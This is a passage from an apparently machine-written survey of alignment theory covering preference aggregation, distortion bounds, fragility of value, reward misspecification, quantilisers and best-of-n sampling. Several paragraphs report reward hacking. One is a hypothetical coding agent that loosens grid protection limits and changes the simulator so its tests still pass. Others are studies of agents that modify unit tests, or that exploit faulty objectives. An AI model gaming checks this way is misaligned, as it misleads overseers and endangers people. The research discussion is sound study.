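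The survey describes a correction that gives less weight to replies with many near-copies in the sample. The correction's guarantee assumes that people's choices change only slightly when a reply changes slightly, so it doesn't cover a typo that everyone notices. Some developers instead reduce the comparisons of each pair to a majority verdict before fitting. The scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many head-to-head contests they win. A wins both of its contests, so this step changes the winner from B to A, even though it looks like cleaning up noisy data.

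Real reward models can't score each reply independently, so they can contradict even unanimous preferences. The survey cites a theorem by Ge and colleagues showing that when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the fitted reward sometimes ranks a reply above one that everybody prefers to it.

### How much welfare can the choices hide?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss as a ratio. The *distortion* of a training method is the best achievable average welfare divided by the average welfare the method delivers, in the worst case and with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means people may get as little as half the welfare they could have had. More generally, a distortion of D limits regret to a fraction 1 − 1/D of the best achievable average.

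They assume that each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, where a reply's score is that person's utility for it multiplied by a shared parameter β. Here β describes how people choose, not the training penalty. When β is large, people almost always pick the reply they value more. When it is small, they often make mistakes, especially when they care less, so the frequency of mistakes gives information about how much they care. If β is 1 in the 60–40 example, 43% of people choose A when the minority cares more and 62% do when the majority cares more, so a large sample would distinguish the two cases. If β is 100, the share is 60% in both.

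Noisy choices would reveal average welfare exactly if the probability of choosing a reply rose linearly with the difference in utility. But the probability levels off as the difference grows, so someone who cares ten times as much has less than ten times the effect on the count. Suppose β is about 4.6, and about 19% of people value one special reply at 1 and every other reply at 0, while the remaining people value the special reply at 0 and every other reply at 0.1. Every comparison then comes out 50–50. The special reply has an average value of 0.187 and the others 0.081, but the data don't show which reply is special. With 100 replies, a learner can do no better than pick at random, which gives people on average less than half the welfare they would get from the special reply.

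Gölz and colleagues use populations like this one to prove that, if each person gives one comparison and there are many replies, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

The lower bound on distortion is about β/2 for large β, and *Nash learning from human feedback* reaches the bound exactly. Standard training without a KL limit has a distortion of at most the square of the bound, and at least about β when β is large.

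| β | Chance of choosing a reply worth 0 over one worth 1 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for standard training without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 25 |

The guarantee gets worse as raters become more reliable, because their choices reveal less about how strongly they feel. Gölz and colleagues consider 2.34 a reasonable worst case, but at that value people could still lose 57% of the achievable welfare.

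Nash learning looks for a random mix of replies that no other mix beats when a random person compares one reply drawn from each. It does this without fitting scores. Suppose a third of people rank three replies A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Each reply loses to one of the others by two to one, and Nash learning gives each with probability 1/3.

The proof of its guarantee bounds the choice curve by a straight line. At β ≈ 4.6, for any person and any replies x and y,

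P(x preferred to y) − 1/2 ≤ 1.15 u(x) − 0.49 u(y)

Because the right side is linear, the inequality also holds for averages over people and over mixes of replies. The Nash mix wins at least half its comparisons with the welfare-maximising mix, so the left side is at least zero. The Nash mix's welfare is therefore at least 0.49/1.15 of the best, which gives the distortion of 2.34. The same proof works when a KL limit keeps the policy near the reference policy, as long as the benchmark is the best policy within that limit.

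Nash learning has a better worst case than standard training, but it can still do worse in a particular case. In the typo example, it picks A, which loses 0.30 if the minority cares more, while standard training happens to pick B.

Standard training can do far worse under a KL limit. Suppose β is 10 and two people in 10,000 value reply b at 1 and everything else at 0. Everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Nearly all comparisons involve c, which almost always wins, but b beats c about 2.5 times in 10,000 and a beats c about 2.2 times in 10,000. If a and b are rare enough in the comparisons, the reward model scores b above a. Suppose also that the reference policy almost never produces c and the KL limit stops training from making c common. Training then moves the policy to b, which has an average value of 0.0002, instead of a, which has an average value of 0.1, or 500 times as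 much.

Gölz and colleagues prove that this factor can grow exponentially with β, and that it has no upper limit if developers choose the two replies in a pair in a correlated way. The exponential example requires comparisons that differ greatly from the reference policy's own output. Gölz and colleagues do not determine how large the distortion can be when the comparisons come from the reference policy itself.

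The floor also depends on collecting only one comparison from each person. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* cites results showing that, under some assumptions about the population, two comparisons per person can identify the whole mix of preferences. But the training method has to use the fact that both answers came from the same person. Standard training and Nash learning don't, so the lower bound still applies to them even with several comparisons per person. The time people take to choose can also carry information about how strong their preferences are.

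### What agreement costs

People who disagree can also exchange information. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) calculates how much they need to exchange to reach agreement. N agents, some human and some AI, assess M objectives, each of which assigns a value from 0 to 1 to every possible state of a task. The agents know different things about the true state and begin with different beliefs about it. They announce numbers, such as their current estimate of an objective, and after each announcement the listeners rule out any state in which the speaker would have announced a different number. They reach *⟨M,N,ε,δ⟩-agreement* when any two agents' estimates of every objective differ by at most ε, with probability above 1 − δ.

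*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version, describes the exchange between a person, Alice, and a robot, Rob. Suppose they are judging whether a dinner is safe for a guest. Alice knows that the guest has a nut allergy, Rob knows that the sauce contains nuts, and each gives the other's fact a 50% chance. The dinner is worth 0 if both facts hold and 1 otherwise. Alice announces an expected value of 0.5. She would have announced 1 if the guest had no allergy, so Rob infers that the guest is allergic and announces 0. Alice then infers that the sauce contains nuts, and they agree.

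Alice and Rob began with the same probabilities. Agents that begin with different probabilities must first build a shared set, and Nayebi's protocol for this can take a number of messages proportional to N² times the number of possible states.

Nayebi proves that, for some problems, every protocol must exchange at least a number of bits proportional to

M × N² × log(1/ε)

This bound is on the number of bits the agents must exchange, and it applies however much computing power they have. Doubling the number of agents quadruples the bits required, while doubling the number of objectives doubles them. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 also only doubles them. For 1,000 agents, 1,000 objectives and ε = 0.01, the expression comes to about 6.6 billion bits, less than a gigabyte, although the theorem leaves a constant factor unspecified. The amount of communication becomes prohibitive when the number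 of objectives is enormous, for example if there is one for every possible state.

Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable and that developers need to agree on a small set. But the paper proves that agents can agree to within any ε above zero, using a number of messages at most proportional to MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²), where D is the largest number of states in any task. The theorem therefore limits how few messages agents can use to agree, but it doesn't limit how closely they can agree.

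Agreement also doesn't guarantee low regret. The criterion compares the agents' estimates with each other, not with the truth, so the agents can agree and still all be wrong. They are also all estimating the same functions, whereas in the 60–40 example people may know all the relevant facts and still want different replies. Exchanging more information would not change that.

### When no ranking fits

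Even one person's values may not fit into a single ranking of outcomes. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues this from population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that several attractive principles in this field contradict each other.

One of his theorems can be illustrated with numbers for welfare, where any level above zero is a life worth living. Suppose a million people at level 100 are at least as good as any population at level 3 or below, however large. Raise the million to 101 and add a great many people at level 1. The outcome is no worse, because nobody is worse off and the added lives are all worth living. Next, put everyone at level 2. If enough people were at level 1, someone who dislikes inequality should find this at least as good. Finally, raise everyone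 to level 3, which is clearly better. The result must be better than the original million, which contradicts the starting assumption because everyone is now at level 3.

Any objective that ranks all populations must contradict one of these steps. Eckersley argues that learning the objective from people does not avoid the problem, because their pairwise choices will contain the same conflict. A reward model that gives each outcome one number has to resolve that conflict, whatever data it learns from.

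Eckersley proposes making the objective uncertain instead. If it can leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, it must leave at least two of the four steps open, because any three determine the fourth. If it assigns probabilities to different rankings, each ranking violates at least one step. The four probabilities of violation therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one step has a 25% or greater chance of being violated. For a cycle of n steps, at least one step has a chance of 1/n or more.

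The theorem sets a floor on the chance of breaking a principle but does not bound the welfare lost. It also casts doubt on the assumption that a true objective exists, and regret is undefined without one. Some philosophers restore the ranking by accepting one of the uncomfortable conclusions. Eckersley replies that nobody agrees on which one to accept, so building one into a powerful system would be irresponsible.

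Eckersley is concerned with systems that affect who lives and how well, such as those that allocate medical care or control weapons. The argument matters little for a chatbot that corrects grammar. One rule he suggests for the high-stakes systems is to act only when the option most likely to be best leads the next by a set margin, and otherwise to ask for supervision.

### Whose welfare, and on what scale?

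A floor measured in average welfare depends on the assumption that different people's utilities can be compared and added, which critics can reject. If people choose reliably, doubling all the minority's utilities would change none of their choices, even between gambles, but it would change the average. We therefore can't tell from choices alone how much one person's utility of 0.9 should count against another's 0.1.

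Gölz and colleagues fix the exchange rate by giving everyone the same β. This treats a noisy chooser as someone who cares less. Suppose two people both value one reply 0.5 above another. One chooses carefully, with a β of 8, and picks the better reply 98% of the time. The other is in a hurry, with a β of 2, and picks it 73% of the time. A learner that assumes a β of 8 for both will estimate that the hurried person values the better reply only 0.125 above the other.

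A different scale can remove the floor. If each person's worst reply counts as 0 and their best as 1, everyone in the 60–40 example has a gap of 1. A is then better by 0.20 on average, however strongly people feel, and their choices are enough to identify it as the better reply. The floor of 0.19 appears only if some people can have more at stake than others, which is hard to deny when one group risks its health and the other a minor inconvenience.

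Refusing to compare people's welfare also creates a problem. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that there is no satisfactory way to turn individual rankings into one social ranking. Eckersley notes that the theorem depends partly on ruling out comparisons between people, and suggests that it may not apply to AI systems that can make such comparisons.

The problem of intensity also arises when utilities are multiplied rather than added, as in *Nash welfare*, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* considers. A reply worth 2 to everyone has the same average utility as one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half, but the first has the higher product. Doubling one person's utilities doubles every reply's product and leaves their order unchanged, so this rule doesn't need a common unit. It still needs each person's zero point and the relative sizes of their utilities,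 and one comparison per person can't supply them. In this example, half the people would choose each reply, just as they would if everyone were indifferent.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that the useful question is whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". He uses the economic relation between a *principal*, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out. Misalignment can arise because the objective is faulty, because people can't see or check what the system does, or because the principals' interests conflict. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. A system can perform almost perfectly and be fully transparent while serving one group to the detriment of another. In predictive policing, for example, the communities most affected have the least power to correct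 the model.

LaCroix concludes that alignment is a matter of governance, in which institutions decide whose interests count and let affected people contest the results. He offers no formula for those decisions, but his question changes how one would report a loss. In the 60–40 example where the minority cares more, each minority member loses 0.9 under A, and each majority member loses 0.1 under B. The average regret of 0.30 for choosing A doesn't show that the minority bears the loss.

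Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) prove bounds for each group separately in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. Their method learns one policy that can reply differently to people in different groups, which may overlap. With enough data, every group named in advance gets the same distortion bound that Nash learning guarantees for the whole population.

The bound is tighter when a group's members want similar things. Let r be the average welfare a group loses because its members share one mix of replies instead of each getting their favourite. Apart from sampling error, the method's loss for that group, compared with the best shared mix, is at most (D − 1)r, where D is the general distortion bound. With D = 2.34 and r = 0.05, the loss is at most 0.067. If everyone in the group has the same favourite and the KL limit allows the policy to choose it, both r and the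 bound on the loss are zero.

Brodkey and colleagues tested this on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training and the ratings to measure welfare. Their method had an average distortion of 1.08 for the worst-off group, against 1.28 for Nash learning. It still adds up utilities within each group, and someone has to choose the groups before training. If the system's data about its users is unrelated to their preferences, dividing them into groups doesn't improve the worst case.

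## Does a small error become a large loss when the optimiser is very capable?

An error too small to matter in a weak system might ruin the results of a strong one. In the best-known version of this worry, which is older than RLHF, Yudkowsky (2009) claims in *Value is Fragile* that a future not shaped by goals inherited reliably and in detail from human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth".

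Carlsmith collects some of Yudkowsky's examples. If a powerful system optimised for everything people value except variety, it might replay one excellent experience forever. If its objective left out consciousness, it might fill the universe with flourishing that nobody feels. Yudkowsky also suggests that the value of the resulting world would fall rapidly as one began to mutate an exact 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness.

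Critics such as Katja Grace point out that these errors are of a very particular kind, since each removes a whole component of value. A model trained on thousands of photographs of faces won't leave out the nostrils, as a person describing a face from memory might. A learned objective may be wrong in many small ways and still lead to a future that people would think wonderful.

The comparison with faces is weaker than it looks because a model that draws typical faces stays close to its examples, whereas an optimiser searches for the highest score. When researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of a vision network, they often get noise or repeated patterns.

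Whether value is fragile depends on how the objective changes and on what the system does with it. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research note, contrasts two changes. Putting a minus sign in front of an objective alters about one bit and produces the worst possible result. But if the objective is a smooth bowl-shaped function, changing its parameters slightly moves the best point only slightly.

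Greater capability can make the loss from some errors in an objective far larger without changing the loss from others. Suppose people want a room at 20°C and their discomfort is the square of the number of degrees it is from that temperature. If a system aims for 20.5°C, their discomfort is 0.25, however powerful its heater is. If the objective has the wrong sign, the system maximises their discomfort, which reaches 100 with a heater that can reach 30°C and 960,400 with a furnace that can reach 1,000°C.

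Carlsmith describes *extremal Goodhart* as the closest thing he has seen to a general argument for fragility. Two objectives may agree on the options a weak system can find but disagree in the much larger space that a strong system searches. Suppose a learned objective scores 1,000 familiar plans correctly, so tests on those plans show no error, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. It scores 999,000 unfamiliar plans over the same range, but those scores are unrelated to the plans' true values, which average 0.01. If a system can find only the familiar plans, the one it scores highest will be worth about 0.999. If it can find all million, the one it scores highest will be unfamiliar 99.9% of the time, and its expected value will be about 0.01.

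The example assumes that the scores become meaningless outside familiar cases, which is the point in dispute. Carlsmith says that the argument needs a better account of when and why the agreement breaks down. He also notes that the argument applies to people. Classical utilitarians, who want the most happiness, and negative utilitarians, who want the least suffering, agree about most everyday cases, but at the extreme one group seeks a universe of bliss and the other an empty one. Carlsmith still thinks that many people's optimised futures would be far better than worthless by other people's standards. If so, small differences in values don't always lead to the large losses that the general argument predicts.

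### One misjudged state

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) formalises one version of the claim. The world has finitely many states, and people and the system each give every state a value from 0 to 1. Training guarantees that the two disagree on at most a fraction β of the states. An optimiser is any process that, as its power grows, concentrates probability on the states the system values most. The system's values are *catastrophic* if every such optimiser, from every starting distribution that includes all states, drives expected human value down to the lowest level available.

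Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic values can pass the test whenever β is at least 1 divided by the number of states, which means that one disagreement is enough. The proof assumes that people don't value all states equally and consider none of them perfect.

Cross and colleagues use the example of a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one makes two trains collide. The system assigns the same values to the first three but values the collision at 1. The optimiser multiplies each setting's starting probability by e^(kg), where g is the system's value for the setting and k is the optimiser's power, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. If all four settings start out equally likely, expected human value is 0.50 at k = 0, 0.49 at k = 1, 0.26 at k = 10 and 0.006 at k = 50. With the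 correct values, it would rise to 0.87 at k = 10.

A junction with 20 switches has 1,048,576 settings, so the test would have to allow a disagreement rate of less than one in a million to exclude catastrophe. The requirement is looser if people regard some states as perfect, because no other state can score higher. If 10 of 1,000 states are perfect and people's values take at least three levels, a catastrophic objective must get at least 11 states wrong. Cross and colleagues find that in a continuous world, catastrophic objectives exist however strict the test is. A false peak can be narrow enough to take up almost none of the sampled cases.

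None of this conflicts with the 2ε bound, because the system misjudges the collision by the full length of the scale. The theorems also show only that a catastrophic objective could pass the test, not how often training would produce one.

### Leaving something out

Yudkowsky's examples concern an objective that omits a value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when such an omission must do harm. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The system's objective increases with some of these attributes and ignores at least one.

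If the optimisation settles at a final state, every ignored attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the system could take a little more from an ignored attribute and use it to increase one that counts. This may not matter much if the minimum is tolerable, so a second theorem gives conditions for a large loss. Choose any level of utility u, however low. Optimisation will eventually push utility down to u or below if two conditions hold:

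- For every level of utility, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Moving far enough in any direction then makes the world either impossible or worse than that level.
- At least one ignored attribute can fall far enough before it reaches its minimum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the first condition holds if, roughly, each further unit of an attribute is worth less than the last relative to the resources it takes.

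Suppose a warehouse has 10 units of effort to divide between speed x and safety y, and utility is 2 − e^(−x) − e^(−y). An equal split gives 1.99. If the system's objective includes only speed and safety can't go below 0, all the effort goes into speed and utility falls to 1.00. But the system may also be able to remove existing protections and put the freed effort into speed. If safety can fall to −1, utility ends at −0.72, and if it can fall to −5, utility ends at −146. The objective is the same in all three cases, and only how far the system can reduce safety differs.

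The argument requires diminishing returns. If utility were x + y, moving effort from safety to speed would never reduce utility, whatever the minimum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommendation system. People value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The system optimises only the first two. It starts with 3 units of each of those and 6.4 of each of the others, for a total utility of 18.8. As it shifts resources, utility first rises to 20, when all four attributes are equal, and then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero. A developer who measured utility early on would have concluded that the objective was good. With these formulas, the loss stops at about 30% of the maximum utility because a negative amount of an attribute uses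 up resources just as a positive one does.

According to Cross and colleagues, Neth (2026) objects that this model covers only objectives that leave out something people value, although an objective can also simplify while still depending on everything they value. But the wrong weights can have the same effect as an omission. A warehouse system that maximised the sum of safety and 1,000 times speed would count both and still put all its effort into speed.

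### How much would a designer have to specify?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how many bits of information about the true objective a learned objective must contain before a very capable system can safely optimise it. Their results concern *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the system brought them about.

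Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe with two benchmarks, on a scale where true rewards run from −1 to 1. The *contemporary value* is the best that a policy can achieve on average if it contains no information about the environment or about what people want. For example, a humanoid robot with a randomly set neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The *primordial value* is the best that a highly capable system can achieve on average when it optimises a reward unrelated to human preferences. They expect this to be close to zero and much lower than the contemporary value, because a highly capable robot with such a reward might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They set a safety threshold between the two values and call performance below it catastrophic.

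In one example, a coding agent runs the software for an energy grid and earns reward for having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts parts of the grid down when sensor readings get too high. The agent loosens those limits and then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass, leaving the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that made random changes would probably never get one accepted.

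If the system's average true reward is to reach the safety threshold v, they prove that the learned objective must contain at least this many bits about the true one:

(1/p) × [v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))]

The *baseline term* b is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the reward at that benchmark. The *attainability* p is the chance, averaged over the environments the system might face, that a capable system could bring about a particular outcome if it tried. If this chance differs between outcomes, p is the highest one.

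The theorem assumes that the system optimises perfectly with knowledge of its environment, but that its objective was fixed without that knowledge. It also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, come from the same distribution, and carry no information about what is attainable.

The factor 1/p comes from the need for a contingency plan. It is like sending someone to a shop that stocks one in a million of all conceivable products, when you don't know which ones. They will buy whichever available product ranks highest on your list. The shop almost certainly won't have your top choice, so you need a ranking that puts something good first for many of the selections the shop might stock.

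Marklund and colleagues prove a simple case in the same way. They sort all outcomes at random into 1/p groups, and only one group, chosen at random, is attainable. The designer doesn't know which one, so the objective must score a safe outcome highest in enough groups to bring the average up to the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 requires this in about half of them. The bracket in the formula measures the average information needed per group, and the groups share no information because their rewards are independent.

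With a threshold of 0.5, a baseline term of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million, the bracket is 2.33 bits and the total is about 2.3 million bits. By the same inequality, an objective with only a tenth as many bits can't achieve an average true reward above about 0.11.

### When is the requirement prohibitive?

The 2.3 million bits come to only about 290 kilobytes, smaller than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the requirement is prohibitive. They suggest that specifying one outcome for the coding agent, including all its future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that a sufficient contingency plan might list millions or billions of outcomes.

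To get from kilobytes to that conclusion, the baseline term has to be almost unimaginably small. These are the requirements with the same threshold and attainability:

| Baseline term | Bits per group | Total | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 740,000 bits | 92 kilobytes |
| 0.01 | 2.33 | 2.3 million bits | 290 kilobytes |
| 10⁻⁶ | 9.0 | 9 million bits | 1.1 megabytes |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 165 | 165 million bits | 21 megabytes |
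| 2^(−8 trillion) | 4 trillion | 4 × 10¹⁸ bits | 500,000 terabytes |

The requirement grows only with the logarithm of 1/b, where b is the baseline term. Even if b were 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the required data would still fit on any phone. It reaches terabytes per group only if a good outcome is about as rare among arbitrary outcomes as a particular terabyte-long file is among all files of that length.

Good outcomes can be very rare. Suppose only one in 10³⁰⁰ of the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible 100-word replies is good, with a reward of 1, and the rest have a reward of 0. The baseline term is then about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵¹, and the requirement is about 250 million bits, or 31 megabytes. The requirement grows roughly in proportion to the length of the output, if each extra word is equally likely to ruin the whole. For the logs of a codebase over many years, it could reach terabytes.

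But describing an outcome in full can take far more information than picking a good one. Most of what the coding agent's logs record, such as the exact millisecond of each request, makes no difference to anyone. If one log in 1,000 describes an acceptable future, about 10 bits are enough to pick an acceptable one from an agreed random list, even if each log takes up a terabyte. The length of the logs therefore doesn't show that acceptable outcomes are rare enough.

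### Do outcomes have to be learned one by one?

Assuming that rewards are independent rules out generalisation. From the fact that one blackout is bad, a learner can infer nothing about a blackout one second later. In the shop, independence rules out an instruction such as "buy food", which would cover millions of products at once.

The assumption that rewards are independent also determines how much there is to know about people's values. A learned objective can't contain more information about the true objective than the true objective contains. If a complete account of what people want fitted into a million bits, sending those bits would be enough, and no correct theorem could require 2.3 million. With independent rewards, each further outcome adds new information, so the length of a complete account is limited only if the number of outcomes is.

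Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and extend the theorem to outcomes grouped into known cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same true reward, and rewards in different cells are still independent. The inequality is the same, except that p is now the chance that a capable system can reach some outcome in a given cell. They argue that grouping outcomes needn't help, because if similar outcomes are attainable together or not at all, reaching a cell is as unlikely as reaching any single outcome in it, and the factor of a million remains.

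This conclusion depends heavily on how attainability is distributed within a cell. Suppose each cell contains a million outcomes, each independently attainable with a probability of one in a million. The probability that a cell contains at least one attainable outcome is then 63%, so the factor 1/p falls from a million to about 1.6. With a baseline term of 0.01, the requirement falls from 2.3 million bits to 3.7 bits.

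Real outcomes probably lie between these extremes. If a grid operator lacks a spare transformer, every plan that needs one is impossible, so similar plans do fail together. But people also group outcomes by features that many different plans can achieve, such as keeping a hospital supplied with power, and a group like that is much easier to reach than any one plan in it. The theorem with cells also doesn't allow for people's judgements carrying over from one group to another, although someone who dislikes blackouts for the harm they do will dislike other causes of the same harm.

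### Does human text already supply the bits?

A choice between two replies gives at most one bit of information. If these choices were the only source of information, a designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons to meet the requirement in the example. Lambert gives a figure of only 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT's reward model. But developers build reward models from pretrained language models, which have already learned from a vast amount of human writing.

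Marklund and colleagues' measure counts information about the true objective from any source, including text. At one byte per character, 290 kilobytes is about the length of a short novel. A terabyte of text contains 8 trillion bits, and if only one in a million of them gave the system new information about what people value, it would receive 8 million bits, or 1 megabyte. The amount of text is therefore sufficient with a baseline term of 0.01, but no realistic collection would be enough with the terabyte-scale baseline term in the last row of the table.

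Enough bits are necessary for safety in this model but don't guarantee it. The information has to be in the learned objective and change which outcomes score best. A language model may be able to describe in detail what people would object to, while the reward model built from it still gives high scores to confident nonsense. John Wentworth has a similar worry about human ratings, that a system might understand what people want and pursue high ratings anyway.

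Human writing may also weaken the case for a long contingency plan. The theorem assumes that the objective contains no information about the environment beyond what the true rewards reveal, but human writing contains a lot of this extra information. Someone who knows that the shop sells groceries can write a much shorter list. The theorem also covers only objectives fixed in advance, whereas developers revise reward models after seeing what their systems do.

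Today's AI systems also aren't the perfect optimisers that the theoretical model assumes. Marklund and colleagues note that developers often stop training early and deploy a system with fixed parameters, so it doesn't explicitly optimise an outcome-based objective while in use. They leave open whether such a system might still behave as if it did.

### How true reward changes with capability

Experiments show how real learning systems approach the limit that the theorems describe. Pan and colleagues trained agents on nine faulty objectives, including average speed as a stand-in for journey time. They made the agents more capable by giving them larger networks, finer control over actions, less noisy observations and longer training. More capable agents often scored higher on the faulty objective but earned a lower true reward.

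Sometimes the true reward fell suddenly. In the traffic simulation, smaller networks let cars merge from the slip road, which is roughly what the designer wanted. Larger networks learned to keep a car off the highway, which raised the average speed. This would have been hard to predict from the smaller networks' results, because those networks had the same faulty objective but hadn't learned the better way to exploit it.

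Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured a more gradual decline in language models. Asking people to judge every output would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true objective. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its labels for pairs of replies. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and tracked its scores under both the smaller models and the true objective.

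The learned score kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. When the system generated n replies and kept the one with the highest learned score, the gain in true score closely followed

d × (α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. For reinforcement learning, log d takes the place of the second d.

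With α = 1 and β = 0.2 (round numbers for illustration, not Gao's estimates), the gain is 0.8 at d = 1, peaks at 1.25 at d = 2.5, and returns to zero at d = 5. Choosing the best of 1,000 replies gives a d of about 2.4, close to the peak. Reaching d = 5 would require choosing the best of roughly 200 billion, so a system that only selects among samples is unlikely to lose everything it gained. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the starting model.

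Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak true score. A larger language model started with a higher true score and gained less from optimisation, but its true score peaked at about the same distance from its starting point, and the gap between learned and true scores was similar. In this experiment, the harm depended more on how far optimisation moved the model than on the model's size. Pan and colleagues found that size mattered more because their bigger networks found strategies that the smaller ones missed.

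Both experiments are from 2022, but the newer trivia and clinical-notes experiments by Dandapanthula and colleagues (2026), described earlier, show the same dependence on how hard the system optimises. The clinical-notes experiment also shows that an early check can mislead. With labels from the original model's notes, a developer who checked after 32 training updates would have seen fewer badly fabricated notes than before training, but by 64 updates there were many more.

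Coding agents now behave in ways similar to the energy-grid example. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2026), cited by Marklund and colleagues, study agents that modify unit tests to improve their benchmark results. In their coding tasks, the tests contradict the written instructions, so an agent can pass only by taking a shortcut. The pass rate therefore measures how often agents exploit a faulty objective, but the loss in each case is a wrong program, which is much less serious than the catastrophes in the theorems.

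## Can the loss be limited without removing the error?

In the experiments of Gao and of Dandapanthula, a faulty objective did little harm, or even helped, until the system optimised it too hard. Developers who can't correct an objective can therefore still protect people by restricting what the system does with it, but every such restriction prevents some of the good the objective could have done.

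### Choosing at random from the better options

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method called the *quantiliser* in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that must make money on the stock market and whose objective ignores the damage from a market crash. Some of the most profitable trades may cause a crash.

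A quantiliser ranks the options by learned score and keeps the highest-scoring ones until they account for a fraction q of the reference policy's choices. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to how often the reference policy would choose it, instead of always taking the top-scoring option.

Suppose each option a has a hidden cost c(a), which is zero or more and which the learned objective leaves out. The quantiliser drops some options and makes the rest at most 1/q times as likely as before, so its probabilities Q satisfy

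Q(a) ≤ π_ref(a) / q for every option a

Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the options gives the guarantee:

expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under π_ref

With q = 0.1, the hidden loss is at most ten times that of the human behaviour the quantiliser starts from. If human traders cause a crash once in a million trades, the quantiliser causes one at most once in 100,000. This limit holds even if nobody knows in advance which trades are dangerous.

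A system that maximises scorer B's score always picks the one worthless reply among the 1,000. A 0.1-quantiliser picks at random from the top 100 replies, with equal chances for each, so it picks the worthless one on average once in 100 attempts.

The 0.1-quantiliser also rarely picks the best reply. If the true values of the other 999 replies are spread evenly from 0 to 0.9, the reference policy averages 0.45 and the 0.1-quantiliser averages 0.85, so its regret is about 0.05. Less than 0.01 of this comes from B's mistake, and the rest comes from choosing at random among 100 replies.

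Choosing q means trading these two losses against each other. At q = 0.01, the quantiliser picks among ten replies. It loses almost nothing through randomness but gives the worthless reply 10% of the time, and its average falls to 0.81. The best setting here is about q = 0.045, but a developer would need to know how common the faulty replies are to work that out.

The quantiliser has the highest expected learned score of any policy with the same guarantee. A policy that makes even one option more than 1/q times as likely breaks the guarantee, because all the hidden loss might lie in that option. Within that limit, the quantiliser puts as much probability as it can on the top-scoring options.

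The limit applies to rare successes as well as rare disasters. If a model proves a hard theorem once in 10,000 attempts, a 0.1-quantiliser built on it succeeds at most once in 1,000. The guarantee also depends on the quality of the reference policy. If 5% of that policy's replies are confident nonsense and the scorer ranks them all at the top, half of the 0.1-quantiliser's replies will be nonsense.

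The trade-off is much worse for long tasks. A robot that applies the rule separately to each of ten actions can make a particular sequence of actions 10¹⁰ times as likely. Applying the rule once, to whole plans, limits the factor to ten but may achieve very little. A reference policy that gets each of 20 steps right half the time completes the task about once in a million attempts, and a 0.1-quantiliser can raise this only to about once in 100,000.

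### Best-of-n sampling

Developers more often use *best-of-n sampling*, in which the system draws n replies from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest learned score. The system can return a reply only if it is among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times its probability under the reference policy. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the expected hidden cost by at most n, the same bound as for a quantiliser with q = 1/n.

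Scorer B's worthless reply wins whenever it appears. The chance that it does is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 1.6% for n = 16 and 63% for n = 1,000. With the same evenly spread values as before, the two methods compare as follows:

| n | Worthless reply, best-of-n | Average true value, best-of-n | Worthless reply, quantiliser with q = 1/n | Average true value, quantiliser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.45 | 0.1% | 0.45 |
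| 10 | 1.0% | 0.81 | 1.0% | 0.85 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.81 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.33 | 100% | 0 |

Both methods improve on the reference policy at first but do worse than it at n = 1,000. Past some point, more computation makes the result worse, and the learned scores do not reflect the decline.

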